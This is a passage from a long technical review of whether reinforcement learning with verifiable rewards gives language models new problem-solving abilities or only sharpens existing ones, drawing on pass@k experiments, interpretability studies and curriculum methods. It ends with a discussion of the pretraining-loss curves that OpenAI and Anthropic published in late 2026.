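The theory can't account for losses like this. If training only reweighted each question's answers as in the formula, pass@k could not fall on any question. Yet when Wu and colleagues compared a model before and after reinforcement learning, with up to 8,192 attempts per question, the trained version solved 48 questions that the original had not, but failed on 175 that the original had solved. Chance explains some of these changes, but probably not such a large imbalance.

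Practice on easier problems could, in principle, enable a model to learn from a problem it almost never solves, and curriculum training relies on this. If practice raised the success rate on that problem from one in 10,000 to one in 100, about one in 13 groups of eight attempts would contain a success, instead of one in 1,250, and the model could then learn from the problem directly.

The single-problem runs give only partial support. Of the ten hard problems, three earned no reward throughout training. Four others also started at a success rate that rounded to zero but finished at 98% or 99%, presumably because training built on a lucky success. Two of those four runs raised the model's MATH500 score, and two lowered it. But all 30 runs scored zero on the hardest test problems, which the base model had failed in all eight attempts. Where training transferred to other problems, it made the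 model more reliable on those it could already sometimes solve. A large and varied training set might do more than a single problem.

### Borrowing a few of the trained model's words

In October 2026, Zhang and colleagues tried to find out which of a trained model's choices produce its better scores. They ran Qwen3-4B-Base and its RLVR-trained version side by side on the same partly written answer. The base model wrote each token as usual unless the two models' most likely next tokens differed. In that case, the program inserted the trained model's choice, and the base model continued from there.

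The two models differed at only about 4% of positions. The table gives single-attempt scores on the 120 AIME problems.

| How the program produced the answer | Score |
|---|---|
| Base model alone | 10.0% |
| Base model, made to begin with "Alright" | 13.2% |
| The same, using the base model's own top choice wherever the models differ | 14.7% |
| Base model, using the trained model's top choice wherever the models differ | 18.4% |
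| Trained model alone | 19.3% |

The borrowed tokens recovered about 90% of the gain from training, with a 95% confidence interval of 77% to 109%. On the easier MATH500 problems, the method recovered 87% to 107% of the gain for three pairs of models, including one pair from Meta's Llama family.

The trained model nearly always opens with "Alright, I have this problem". Making the base model start with "Alright" raised its score by three points, about a third of the gain from training. The opening probably steers the base model towards text in which someone works carefully through a problem.

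The trained model writes "Wait" nearly six times per answer, while the base model hardly ever does. Zhang and colleagues tried inserting "Wait" whenever the base model began a new heading straight after a formula, but the score fell to 4.5%. In a sample of successful answers, words such as "Wait" and "Alright" made up only about 2% of the borrowed tokens, and three quarters were ordinary changes of wording. The benefit seems to depend on making the right change at the right point.

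These answers averaged about 6,200 tokens, so four per cent amounts to roughly 250 borrowed tokens per answer, and each borrowed token influenced everything the base model wrote after it. The answers were nearly twice as long as the base model's own and almost as long as the trained model's.

Individually, the borrowed tokens support the sharpening claim, because each one, though not the base model's first choice, may well have been a close second. Together, they support it less clearly. If the base model gave each of 250 tokens a probability of one half, it would produce the whole set about once in 10^75 attempts. That figure greatly exaggerates the difficulty, because many of the changes are harmless rewordings and many other texts reach the same answer. Still, modest changes in probability multiply, as in the earlier example of a problem with 20 steps.

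With 256 attempts, the mixed system solved 67.5% of the problems, compared with 61.4% for the trained model. The mixed system led the base model by nearly as much, but that lead could be due to chance. So the trained model's choices are more useful than its results with many attempts suggest. Training had also made the trained model's answers more alike, and the mixed system kept more of the base model's variety.

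Training can make a model's answers more consistent without making each token more predictable. Wu and colleagues drew 32 answers per question from several models and measured the spread of the final answers and of individual tokens using entropy, which is zero when the outcome is certain. In one model, training raised accuracy from 54.5% to 65.4% and cut the entropy of the final answers from 1.30 to 0.66, but raised the entropy of individual tokens from 0.44 to 0.52, so the model reached fewer answers by more varied routes. In other models, both kinds of entropy fell.

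### Attention heads, features and error signals

In *Thinking Sparks!*, Park, Jeong and Kang (2025) studied the computations inside the model. They looked at its attention heads, the hundreds of components that let it draw on earlier parts of a text as it writes the next token. For a given problem, they estimated how much each connection between components affected the output and kept the strongest connections. They compared the connections kept before and after training, and called a head "emergent" if it mattered only afterwards.

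Training a model to imitate worked solutions produced many emergent heads, most of which lasted. GRPO produced only a few, which came and went during training, and their number rose and fell with the reward. Park and colleagues conclude that GRPO mainly makes better use of knowledge and pathways the model already has.

One of their experiments supports this fairly directly. They halved the strength of heads that had emerged early in GRPO training, but did so in the original model, before GRPO training. Its AIME score dropped from 13.3% to 3.3%, so those heads were already useful. But the drop was only three problems out of 30, and the same change raised the model's MATH score from 56% to 63%.

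Switching heads off altogether also gave mixed results. In a small model trained by imitation, disabling the emergent heads lowered scores on all four benchmarks, but in a larger one it raised the 2024 AIME score from 40% to 53%. A Llama model was also an exception to the pattern for GRPO, gaining many new heads across its early and middle layers. Park and colleagues suggest this happened because it started out weaker at maths and had more to learn.

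*Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (May 2026) appears to reach the opposite conclusion. The researchers used a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that breaks a model's internal activity into thousands of "features", only a few of which are active at any moment. They scored each feature by how strongly it responded to words associated with reasoning, and tracked the scores across 29 saved versions of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B during GRPO training. The scores of thirteen features started near zero and rose steadily. One of these features responds to the phrase that introduces a final answer, another to the start of a planned step such as "Identify the condition", and a third to "we can write" before a new equation. The researchers conclude that reinforcement learning built these features from scratch.

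That conclusion is stronger than the evidence supports. The autoencoder was trained on the final version of the model, so it was bound to be best at describing patterns prominent in that version. Three of the features also track stock phrases, and could have risen just because the model began using those phrases more.

New features don't necessarily mean new ability, either. Training only on problems the model had failed eight times produced 35 features that other training didn't, compared with four or five for easier problems. But training on the failed problems barely improved the model's scores.

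In November 2026, Bangera and Gupta reported an internal signal that hardly changed. They took correct solutions to school maths problems from OLMo-2-1B, a small open model, and inserted an arithmetic mistake into an early step, for example by adding 3 to one of the numbers. They then trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's internal activity, to tell flawed solutions from sound ones. They measured how often the probe rated a flawed solution as more likely to be flawed than a sound one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

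Across 13 saved versions of the model, the probe scored between 0.80 and 0.84, with no clear trend. The same method did detect change at the final answer, where a probe distinguished early versions of the model from late ones with a score of 0.93. At the reasoning steps, it did little better than guessing.

Bangera and Gupta conclude that reinforcement learning changes what the model puts forward but not its reasoning. But their experiment gave reasoning little chance to change. The model's single-attempt score rose only from 58.0% to 61.3%, and the first version they examined had already had 200 steps of training, so they would have missed any earlier change. Their probe also tests only one part of reasoning, detecting arithmetic slips.

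### How these findings can all hold

The attention-head and feature studies used the same base model and the same algorithm, GRPO, and much of their disagreement is about what counts as new. Training can't add attention heads, because the model's design fixes their number. An emergent head existed before training and became important during it. A feature is a pattern of activity across many parts of the model, and existing parts can produce a new pattern. GRPO could therefore both reuse existing heads and create new features.

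The word-swapping experiment suggests how this might happen. A different word at an important point leads the model to write text it seldom wrote before, such as a check for double counting. As it processes that text, heads and features that used to be quiet become active. This can happen without the model getting better at detecting arithmetic mistakes.

Zhang and colleagues suggest that training may make a model better at detecting when its reasoning has gone wrong. The flat probe results count against this, at least for simple slips in one small model. The error signal may instead have been there from the start, with training making the model more likely to act on it. Running the same probe at the points where a trained model writes "Wait" would help distinguish the two explanations.

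The sharpening and expansion claims make different predictions about problems that a base model fails thousands of times in a row, but these experiments provide the least evidence about such problems. The hard problems in the feature study were ones the model had failed only eight times, and the successful answers that Zhang and colleagues examined word by word were to problems it had failed only 16 times.

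## Can trained reasoning models solve problems their base models cannot?

To test this directly, researchers have a base model and its RLVR-trained version attempt the same problems hundreds of times each, then count the problems that each model solves at least once. The trained model usually solves far more in the first few attempts, but in many experiments the base model overtakes it as the number of attempts grows.

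A hypothetical test of ten problems shows how the two curves can cross. On each attempt, the base model has a 2% chance of solving any given problem, while the trained model has a 90% chance on seven problems and no chance on the other three.

| Attempts per problem | Base model solves | Trained model solves |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 63% |
| 10 | 18% | 70% |
| 60 | 70% | 70% |
| 100 | 87% | 70% |

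Anyone who needs a single answer should prefer the trained model, but it has lost three problems that the base model would eventually solve.

A crossing like this shows that the trained model has lost the ability to solve some problems, but it may also have learned to solve new ones. Suppose the test has an eleventh problem, which the base model can never solve and the trained model solves 90% of the time. After 100 attempts the base model still leads, by 79% to 73%, even though training has produced a new ability.

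### The original comparison

In April 2025, Yue and colleagues published the comparison that started the dispute. They mostly used models that other groups had already trained.

| Subject | Models before RLVR | Benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Maths | Qwen2.5 (7, 14 and 32 billion weights), Qwen2.5-Math-7B, Llama-3.1-8B | GSM8K, MATH500, Minerva, OlympiadBench, AMC 2023, AIME 2024 |
| Programming | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | LiveCodeBench, HumanEval+, MBPP+ |
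| Maths with pictures | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | MathVista, MathVision |

Only the maths comparisons start from true base models. The starting models in the other two subjects had already received some training after pretraining. In maths, each model got 128 attempts per problem on the easier benchmarks and up to 1,024 on the harder ones.

The trained models led when given few attempts, but the base models caught up after tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a set of university-level science and maths questions, the 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 points ahead after 128 attempts. On AIME 2024, one trained model began nearly 30 points ahead but lost its lead as the number of attempts grew.

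Yue and colleagues also looked at individual problems. Qwen2.5-7B solved 23 of the 30 AIME problems at least once. Its trained version solved 19 of the same 23 and no others. In a sample of about 50 programming problems, the starting model solved 23 and the trained model solved 20, including one that the starting model had missed.

Yue and colleagues concluded that current RLVR methods produce no fundamentally new reasoning and that a trained model's reasoning remains limited by its base model. They based this partly on a test of whether the base model would plausibly have written the trained model's answers. The base model gave those answers probabilities as high as those of its own more likely answers, but the test covered only two AIME problems. The researchers suggested that larger-scale training, better exploration or repeated interaction with an environment might do more than current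 methods.

One of their comparisons shows that pass@k can detect when training expands the range of problems a model can solve. They tested a version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B trained by distillation, which here meant learning to imitate solutions written by DeepSeek-R1, a much larger reasoning model. The distilled model scored clearly higher than the base model at every number of attempts, so a small model can learn new solutions when it is shown them.

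The evidence that RLVR narrows the range of problems a model can solve depends on how long training lasts. Yue and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 2,000 problems from Omni-MATH, a collection of olympiad-level maths problems, and tested it on 821 others from the collection and on MATH500. Scores are percentages.

| Training steps | Omni-MATH, 1 attempt | Omni-MATH, 256 attempts | MATH500, 1 attempt | MATH500, 256 attempts |
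|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2 | 69.1 | 34.5 | 96.2 |
| 150 | 25.1 | 68.3 | 74.4 | 97.2 |
| 300 | 27.1 | 66.6 | 75.4 | 96.0 |
| 450 | 28.3 | 63.9 | 76.3 | 95.4 |

By step 150, the model had made most of its single-attempt gain, and its score at 256 attempts had barely dropped. In a comparison of six reinforcement-learning algorithms, all six trained models scored slightly above the base model on MATH500 at 256 attempts, and three did so on Omni-MATH. These differences are too small to show that training expands the range of problems a model can solve, but they suggest that moderate training leaves that range roughly unchanged and that it shrinks later.

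### Right answers from wrong reasoning

The first reply is that the base model's high scores are partly luck. This is a serious worry on AIME, where 1,024 random guesses would include the right answer 64% of the time.

Wen, Liu and colleagues proposed a stricter measure, CoT-Pass@K, in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025). It counts an attempt only if both the final answer and the reasoning in the chain of thought (CoT) are correct. It is calculated like pass@k, but with the number of fully correct attempts in place of the number of correct answers.

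They compared Qwen2.5-32B with DAPO-Qwen-32B, its RLVR-trained version, using up to 1,024 attempts per problem. On ordinary pass@k, the base model caught up, as Yue and colleagues had found. On CoT-Pass@K, the trained model stayed ahead at every number of attempts on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025. The two models differed little on MATH500 and AMC 2023, where the base model quickly found sound solutions, and the trained model showed no improvement on Minerva.

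Wen and colleagues had too many solutions to read by hand, so they used an 8-billion-weight reasoning model to judge them. It checked each solution several times, and they reported results under lenient, majority and strict rules. They also checked some of its verdicts on the hardest problems by hand. The judge could still have biased the comparison, because it had to reject incomplete as well as false reasoning, which could penalise a base model that reaches a valid answer but skips steps.

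Yue and colleagues had anticipated the objection that the models were guessing. They read the successful solutions to problems that the models solved less than 5% of the time. On GSM8K, the base model had at least one valid solution for 24 of 25 such problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. On AIME 2024, after they removed problems that were easy to guess, the base model had one for five out of six, leaving out one unclear case, and the trained model for four out of six. Guessing also can't easily explain their programming results, because a program has to pass a set of tests. The AIME samples are tiny, though, and Wen and colleagues' test covers far more attempts on a newer exam. Guessing probably explains much of the base model's advantage on AIME after many attempts, but not the whole pattern across subjects.

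Wen and colleagues also proved that RLVR can improve reasoning it never checks. Let p be the share of a model's attempts with correct reasoning, α the chance that correct reasoning leads to the right answer, and β the chance that faulty reasoning does. The average reward is μ = pα + (1 − p)β. In a large group of attempts with reward standard deviation σ, the average advantages are

correct reasoning: (α − μ)/σ = (1 − p)(α − β)/σ

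faulty reasoning: (β − μ)/σ = −p(α − β)/σ.

If α is larger than β, training favours correct reasoning on average. For example, with p = 20%, α = 90% and β = 10%, correct reasoning gets an advantage of +1.46 and faulty reasoning gets −0.36.

The proof requires the model to produce correct reasoning at least occasionally, and the sharpening claim also predicts that training will make such reasoning more common, so the proof doesn't settle the dispute. Progress can also be slow. When Wen and colleagues repeated the DAPO training, after 180 steps the model answered most of the easier training questions correctly almost every time, but a substantial share of those correct answers still came from flawed reasoning.

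### Longer training

Another reply is that the early experiments stopped too soon. The main example is ProRL (prolonged reinforcement learning). According to Wen and colleagues, its developers saw new reasoning patterns emerge but also acknowledged a loss of range, as measured by pass@k. The developers suspected that earlier experiments had covered only one subject and ended before the models began to explore.

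In Yue and colleagues' longer run, results with 256 attempts per problem got steadily worse as training continued, which seems to contradict this. But the run drew 128 problems per step from a pool of 2,000, so over 450 steps the model trained on each problem about 29 times. Repeated training on the same problems may not have the same effect as training on a wider range.

Wen and colleagues cite a second counterexample, AceReason-Nemotron, a model trained with reinforcement learning on maths and code. Its developers reported statistically significant improvements in pass@k for up to 1,024 attempts, with a lasting lead on LiveCodeBench. This conflicts with Yue and colleagues' programming results, and lucky guesses are unlikely to explain either finding. The projects used different models, problems and amounts of training, and the results don't show which of these caused the disagreement.

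### Gains hidden by losses

A model can gain the ability to solve some problems and still solve fewer in total, as in the eleven-problem example. Yuan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* that standard RLVR makes this likely.

Training usually samples eight attempts per problem. If one succeeds, the estimated success rate is one in eight. At that rate, the model would almost certainly solve the problem within 256 attempts, so more training on it can't noticeably raise pass@256. The slope of the pass@k formula, k(1 − p)^(k−1), measures how much a small increase in the success rate p raises pass@k. For k = 256, it falls from 256 at p = 0 to less than a trillionth at p = 1/8. Yet standard RLVR keeps training on such problems, which makes the model's most frequent solutions even more common and can crowd out rare solutions to other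 problems.

Yuan and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B for 20 passes through the 7,500 problems of the MATH training set. Between the fifth and the twentieth pass, the average single-attempt score on Minerva and OlympiadBench rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while the score at 256 attempts fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

The base model failed 265 problems from AIME 2025, Minerva and OlympiadBench in all 256 attempts at each. After two passes through the training set, the trained model solved 70 of them at least once in 256 new attempts.

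Most of those 70 are weak evidence. If a model's true success rate on a problem is one in 256, it has a 37% chance of failing 256 times and then a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in the next 256. Running the base model again would therefore also have solved some of the problems. Yuan and colleagues worked out how surprising each result was. If the success rate hasn't changed, and c successes turn up across the two sets of attempts, the chance that all of them fall in the second set is

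(256 choose c) / (512 choose c),

or roughly 1/2^c. That is 50% for one success and 3% for five. Of the 70 newly solved problems, 43 had one success and only three had five or more.

At the end of training, the model could solve 38 of the 265 problems but could no longer solve 152 of the 711 that the base model had solved. The base model had solved 32 of those 152 at least five times, so the evidence for losses is much stronger than the evidence for gains. Three clear gains still contradict the strictest form of the sharpening claim if "any practical number of attempts" means 256, but not if it means 10,000.

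A second experiment trained the model only on problems where all eight attempts had failed. GRPO provides no training signal on these problems, but Yuan and colleagues used a different rule that lowers the probability of every wrong answer. This raised pass@256 above the base model's on the harder benchmarks, while training only on more frequently solved problems tended to lower it. The choice of problems therefore matters, but the experiment doesn't show that the model learned to solve problems it couldn't solve before, because eight failures are a weak test. A model with a 99% chance of solving a problem within 256 attempts will still fail all of its first eight attempts 87% of the time.

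The full method gives most weight to problems with few or no successes and none to those the model already solves at least half the time. On OlympiadBench, it raised the single-attempt score from 28.5% to 37.1% but left the score at 256 attempts unchanged at 78.5%. On MATH500 and Minerva, the score at 256 attempts rose by less than half a point. Only AIME 2025 showed a large increase, from 53.3% to 63.3%, a difference of three problems in a single training run. The method is useful because it mostly avoids the usual losses, but larger gains would be needed to show that it expands the set of problems the model can solve.

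### Why training loses solutions

In theory, reinforcement learning should make every correct answer more likely. Zhou (2026), in *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary*, attributes the loss of some correct answers to the small number of attempts in each training group. If the model rarely solves a problem, most groups contain no correct answer to reinforce. Meanwhile, training on other problems keeps changing the same weights, so the model may lose the rare solution before training can reinforce it.

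Zhou simplifies this into an all-or-nothing model. Suppose that the base model solves a problem with probability w, and that training ends with the model always using either a correct approach or a wrong one. The change in pass@k is

+(1 − w)^k if it settles on the correct approach

−[1 − (1 − w)^k] if it settles on the wrong one.

For a problem with w = 2%, settling on the correct approach raises the success rate at one attempt by 98 points, while settling on the wrong one lowers it by only 2. At 100 attempts, the correct approach adds 13 points and the wrong one subtracts 87. Training can therefore greatly improve single-attempt results while losing many of the solutions that repeated attempts could find. It helps most where correct answers are common enough to appear in a training group, and does the most harm where they are rare. If the base model never produces a correct answer to a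 problem, training cannot lower its success rate on that problem.

Zhou's remedy is to keep the model close to its base on problems it failed in all eight attempts, and to train normally on the rest. Yuan and colleagues instead give the failed problems the most weight. Zhou reports good results, but the figures are hard to rely on. The paper reports more losses among rarely solved problems (654) than among all problems (201), and one newly trained model's scores match some of Yue and colleagues' published results to the decimal.

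A model that stops finding a solution may still have the skill behind it. Zhou and Li (2026), in *Locked at the Entrance, Open Inside*, studied Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines three or four numbers to reach a target. A program can list every solution, so they could see exactly which ones a model stopped finding. They trained Qwen2.5-3B and tested it on 150 puzzles.

| Training step | Solved in 1 attempt | Solved in 256 attempts | Share of all solutions found in 320 attempts |
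|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 22.8% | 9.7% |
| 50 | 5.1% | 59.6% | 33.7% |
| 150 | 32.3% | 45.7% | 15.2% |
| 275 | 28.5% | 38.5% | 11.1% |

At the end of training, the model still solved more problems than the base model when both had 256 attempts at each problem. Part of the early improvement probably came from learning the answer format, since fewer than 3% of the base model's answers were in a valid format. After step 50, the range of problems the trained model could solve shrank.

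Zhou and Li then supplied only the first number and operation of a solution, such as "Let me try: 4 *". For openings that the final model rarely chose, this raised its rate of completing a solution from 1.8% to 21.2%. The model from step 50 reached 11.3% with the same help, so training after that step had made the model better at completing these solutions, even though it now rarely began them. Every supplied opening could lead to a solution, which made the task easier, but this was true for both versions, so the comparison between them is fair. In puzzles like these, a fall in pass@k partly reflects less variety in first steps.

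### Combining simple skills

The losses above don't affect the argument that reliable small steps add up to new solutions. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (February 2026) tests this argument on four invented symbol systems that can't have been in the models' pretraining data. In one, each letter stands for a number from 0 to 25, and combining two strings means adding them letter by letter, starting again at A after Z. For example, combining ACZ with BBC gives BDB.

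In one study, researchers trained small Qwen, Llama and Gemma models only on single operations and tested them on chains of two to five. Of the problems that a model had failed in all 128 attempts before training, 22.6% had a success rate of at least one in eight afterwards, and the average success rate on that 22.6% was about 60%. Multiplying a model's accuracies on the separate steps predicted its accuracy on whole chains well, with correlations between 0.69 and 0.96.

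This is better evidence of expansion than a few extra successes in 256 attempts, because a rise from 0 successes in 128 attempts to around 60% is far too large to be chance. Some of the improvement may come from learning the rules or the answer format, since rewards began near zero even on single operations. Training also made the Llama and Gemma models worse at some steps they had already mastered.

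Whether these gains count as new depends on the number of attempts allowed. If a base model fails a problem 128 times, that shows only that its success rate is probably below 2.3%. The researchers give the example of a five-step problem on which training raises the success rate of each step from 30% to 70%, so the chance of solving the whole problem rises from 0.24% to 17%. But a base model with a 0.24% success rate would have a 92% chance of solving the problem at least once in 1,024 attempts, the most that Yue and colleagues used, so the sharpening claim would still hold at that number of attempts.

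The result is harder to call mere sharpening when the chain is longer, as in the earlier 20-step example. This is the strongest argument for expansion, though it assumes that the model can link the steps and that one error doesn't make the next more likely.

### Adding a teacher

Researchers can train a model on worked solutions to problems it never solves. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (June 2026) describes a three-round method. In each round, the researchers gave the model 256 attempts at each problem to find the problems it rarely or never solved. They then trained it on 20 to 43 worked solutions to such problems, written by a teacher model, and ran ordinary GRPO on problems of suitable difficulty.

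Curriculum training raised the average score at 256 attempts by 9.8 percentage points across five models with 7 or 8 billion weights, while ordinary RLVR lowered it by 0.5. The base models had failed to solve 538 problems on AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and MATH500, counting each model's failures separately. The curriculum-trained models solved 226 of these but failed on 38 that the base models had solved.

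The curriculum study uses a teacher's worked solutions, so it tests distillation and reinforcement learning together. Yue and colleagues had already found that distillation expands the range of problems a model can solve. The study compares its method with the base models and with ordinary RLVR, but not with training on the worked solutions alone, so we can't tell how much the reinforcement learning contributed. Still, the method would need only a few worked solutions to start RLVR on problems where it otherwise learns nothing.

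The paper's baseline scores also look too low. It reports that Qwen2.5-7B scores 17.7% on MATH500 with one attempt, about half of what Yue and colleagues measured. It reports only 15.2% for DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, the reasoning model that Wen and colleagues relied on to judge solutions to competition problems. If the tests cut off long answers or failed to recognise correct ones, some of the improvement could come from learning to write answers in a form that is marked correct. Some single-attempt scores also differ between the paper's tables. One trained model scores 63.9% on MATH500 in one table and 46.1% in another. These problems make the 9.8-point gain uncertain, although one would expect adding a teacher to improve scores.

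### Problems with the Qwen models

Most of this evidence comes from Alibaba's Qwen models, and two features of them weaken the arguments on both sides.

Qwen models can improve even when the reward carries little or no information about mathematics. Researchers have raised their scores by training on a single problem, and by using "spurious" rewards, including random ones, that don't depend on whether an answer is correct. Yuan and colleagues suggest that some of these gains come from answer format. A grading program that looks for a final answer in a box rewards the model for using the box as well as for solving the problem. When Yuan and colleagues accepted a correct answer in any box, the base model's scores rose on every benchmark.

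A higher score after RLVR may only mean that the model presents its answers better, which counts against expansion. It also counts against sharpening if almost any training signal improves a Qwen model's scores, because an experiment on Qwen may then show little about what informative rewards can teach. A control run with random rewards would help separate better presentation from the effect of informative rewards, especially if it also measured pass@k at large k.

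The second feature is possible contamination, meaning that Qwen's pretraining data may have included test problems or their solutions. A base model that has memorised a solution may produce it once in several hundred attempts. That would raise its pass@k and make it seem able to work out a problem when it had only memorised the solution. Contamination could also make RLVR look better than it is, because training could reward the model for recalling a solution instead of working one out.

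Wen and colleagues could not tell whether Qwen2.5-32B did well on MATH500 and AMC 2023 because the problems were easy or because they were in its training data, which Alibaba hasn't published. AIME 2025 avoids this uncertainty because it appeared after the model's training data ended, and the trained model's lead on CoT-Pass@K was clearest there. The invented symbol systems avoid it too. The results on both favour the view that training adds something. However, Yue and colleagues saw the curves cross for Llama-3.1-8B too, so the crossing isn't peculiar to Qwen.

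### From small models to frontier systems

The largest model in these experiments has 32 billion weights, and most have between 3 and 8 billion. Their training typically used a few thousand to 17,000 problems, nearly all in maths, and lasted a few hundred steps. DeepSeek trained the first version of R1, a far larger model, for 10,400 steps. The leading companies also train on a wider range of tasks, but they rarely release their base models, so outsiders usually can't repeat the comparison on their systems.

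Some of the findings should hold for models of any size because they follow from arithmetic. A model learns nothing from GRPO when every attempt in a group fails, and if it already solves a problem often, more training on that problem can't raise pass@256 much. Training a large model too long on too few problems can also make it lose rare solutions.

The position of the boundary is much less likely to carry over to larger models. A larger base model can solve more hard problems at least occasionally, which gives reinforcement learning more to build on. But it also means more of what the trained model does was already within the base model's reach, so greater size doesn't clearly favour either side of the debate. Yuan and colleagues say their results still need testing on larger models and more varied training data.

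The case for expansion is stronger for longer tasks. In these studies, a model writes each maths answer in one go and cannot run a program or see an error message. An agent may have to get dozens of actions right in a row, so the argument about long chains applies especially to agents. Yue and colleagues suggested that training with this kind of repeated interaction might overcome the limits they had found, but neither their experiments nor the later ones described here trained a model that way.

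## How much of the progress since GPT-4 came from better base models?

Experiments on small models hold the base model fixed, so any gain must come from the later training. The leading companies improve both at once, and for years they kept their base models' results secret. In late 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each published a record of pretraining loss, giving outsiders their first evidence of how much the base models improved, and when.

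OpenAI's record came out on 22 November in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, an essay by its chief scientist (Pachocki, 2026). He argued that the many other techniques in modern AI are mostly "harnessing" the intelligence that comes from pretraining, and proposed that developers agree on limits to loss until they can monitor their models better. Anthropic's chief science officer replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's own curve and pointed out that loss doesn't depend on reinforcement learning, so a limit on loss would miss whatever reinforcement learning adds.

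### How log-perplexity is measured

To measure log-perplexity, researchers give a base model text it hasn't seen and look up the probability it assigned to each token that actually came next. They take the negative natural logarithm of each probability and average the results. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains this with the sentence "I really like chocolate". Suppose, with invented figures, that the model gives "really" a probability of 5%, "like" 40% and "chocolate" 10%. Then

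loss = (−ln 0.05 − ln 0.40 − ln 0.10) / 3 = (3.00 + 0.92 + 2.30) / 3 = 2.07.

Perplexity is e^2.07, or about 7.9.

OpenAI's models have losses below 1 because the test text is code, which is more predictable than prose. A loss of 0.91 means that the model typically gives the correct next token a probability of about 40% (the geometric mean), and a loss of 0.76 means about 47%. These probabilities multiply across tokens, so over a passage of 100 tokens, the model with the lower loss gives the correct text a probability about three million times higher.

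The test text must be absent from the training data, or a model could predict it from memory, so OpenAI uses its own private code. In remarks quoted in *GPT 4.5*, a page of notes on that model, OpenAI staff call this code their best such test and joke that a model is its "monorepo loss", meaning its loss on the single repository that holds the company's code.

### OpenAI's record

GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that GPT-5.2's loss differed little from GPT-4's, though it came out almost three years later. The exception was the much larger GPT-4.5, which had about the same loss as the later GPT-5.5.

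Loss began to fall steeply with GPT-5.3 in early 2026. OpenAI's models have since dropped below 0.8, and a model with a loss of about 0.76 began to produce major results in mathematics. The series ends with GPT-6.2 Astra and an unreleased internal model with an even lower loss.

The reasoning model o3, released in April 2025, had a loss of about 0.902. The loss fell by 0.15 from GPT-4 to the model at 0.76, and less than a tenth of that fall had happened by the time of o3. Mowshowitz concludes that OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025, apart from GPT-4.5, came almost entirely from post-training and the shift to reasoning models.

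METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, measured the change of pace by fitting two connected straight lines to the losses of OpenAI's released models (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, 2026). The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that the multiple could be anywhere from about four to ten, depending on how one fits the lines. The first line also averages two quite different periods, the large drop from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 and the nearly flat stretch that followed.

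Scaling laws predict the opposite. Under the curve L(C) = aC^b + c, each tenfold increase in compute removes the same fraction of the remaining reducible error, so each drop in loss is smaller than the last. If compute grows at a steady rate, the loss should therefore level off. A faster fall means that OpenAI either increased compute much more quickly or found better data and methods. Raschka would like to see the same chart plotted against training compute, which would help separate these explanations, but OpenAI hasn't published one.

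It's also hard to judge how big a fall of 0.15 is, because nobody knows c, the lowest error any model could reach on this code. If c is 0.6, the removable error has halved since GPT-4, from 0.31 to 0.16. If c is 0.3, it has shrunk by only a quarter. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) lists this unknown floor among four weaknesses of the measure that Pachocki acknowledges. Another is that the measure leaves out advances made after pretraining, so he and Kaplan agree on more than their exchange might suggest.

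### Doubts about the shape of the curve

OpenAI changed its tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Mowshowitz relays a concern that the published figures may not correct for this. Suppose the old tokenizer cuts a file into 1,000 tokens and the new one cuts it into 900. At a loss of 0.91 per token, GPT-4's total loss on the file is 910. A model that predicts the file equally well with the new tokenizer has the same total loss over fewer tokens, or 1.01 per token. A new model that scores 0.904 per token has a total loss of 814, about 11% lower than GPT-4's, although its loss per token is less than 1% lower.

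So the flat stretch may hide some real progress between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. The tokenizer doesn't affect comparisons among GPT-4o, o1 and o3, which all use the newer one. A tokenizer change also probably doesn't explain the fall in 2026. For the figure to fall from 0.90 to 0.76 without real improvement, OpenAI would have had to adopt a tokenizer that splits code into 18% more tokens, which would make every model slower and more expensive to run.

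OpenAI admits that the test set is small. This matters less for comparisons between models, because they are all tested on the same text, so an unusually easy or hard sample shifts all the scores together. The gap of 0.002 between GPT-4o and o3 is meaningless, but the small test set can't plausibly explain a fall of 0.14.

Toby Ord, the philosopher who doubts that reinforcement learning is efficient, suspects that the curve's shape is an artefact of measurement. One of his concerns is that recent models train on more code, which makes them better at predicting OpenAI's code even if they have improved at nothing else. Raschka, who thinks the progress is real, also says developers can still tune the share of code in the training mix.

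In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov tested base models with public weights on code, web text and a mixture of other material, all written after the models' training data ended. The three scores correlated strongly, so a base model that predicted code well usually predicted the other text well too. This makes Ord's explanation less likely, though OpenAI in particular may still have moved heavily towards code in 2026. Mowshowitz also doubts that the shape is an artefact.

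Anthropic's loss curve is a partial check on OpenAI's, since a different company measured it on different text. According to Techkoll, METR's researchers think Anthropic's loss also fell faster in 2026, though less clearly than OpenAI's. But Anthropic tested on its own code, so a general shift towards code in training would lower both curves.

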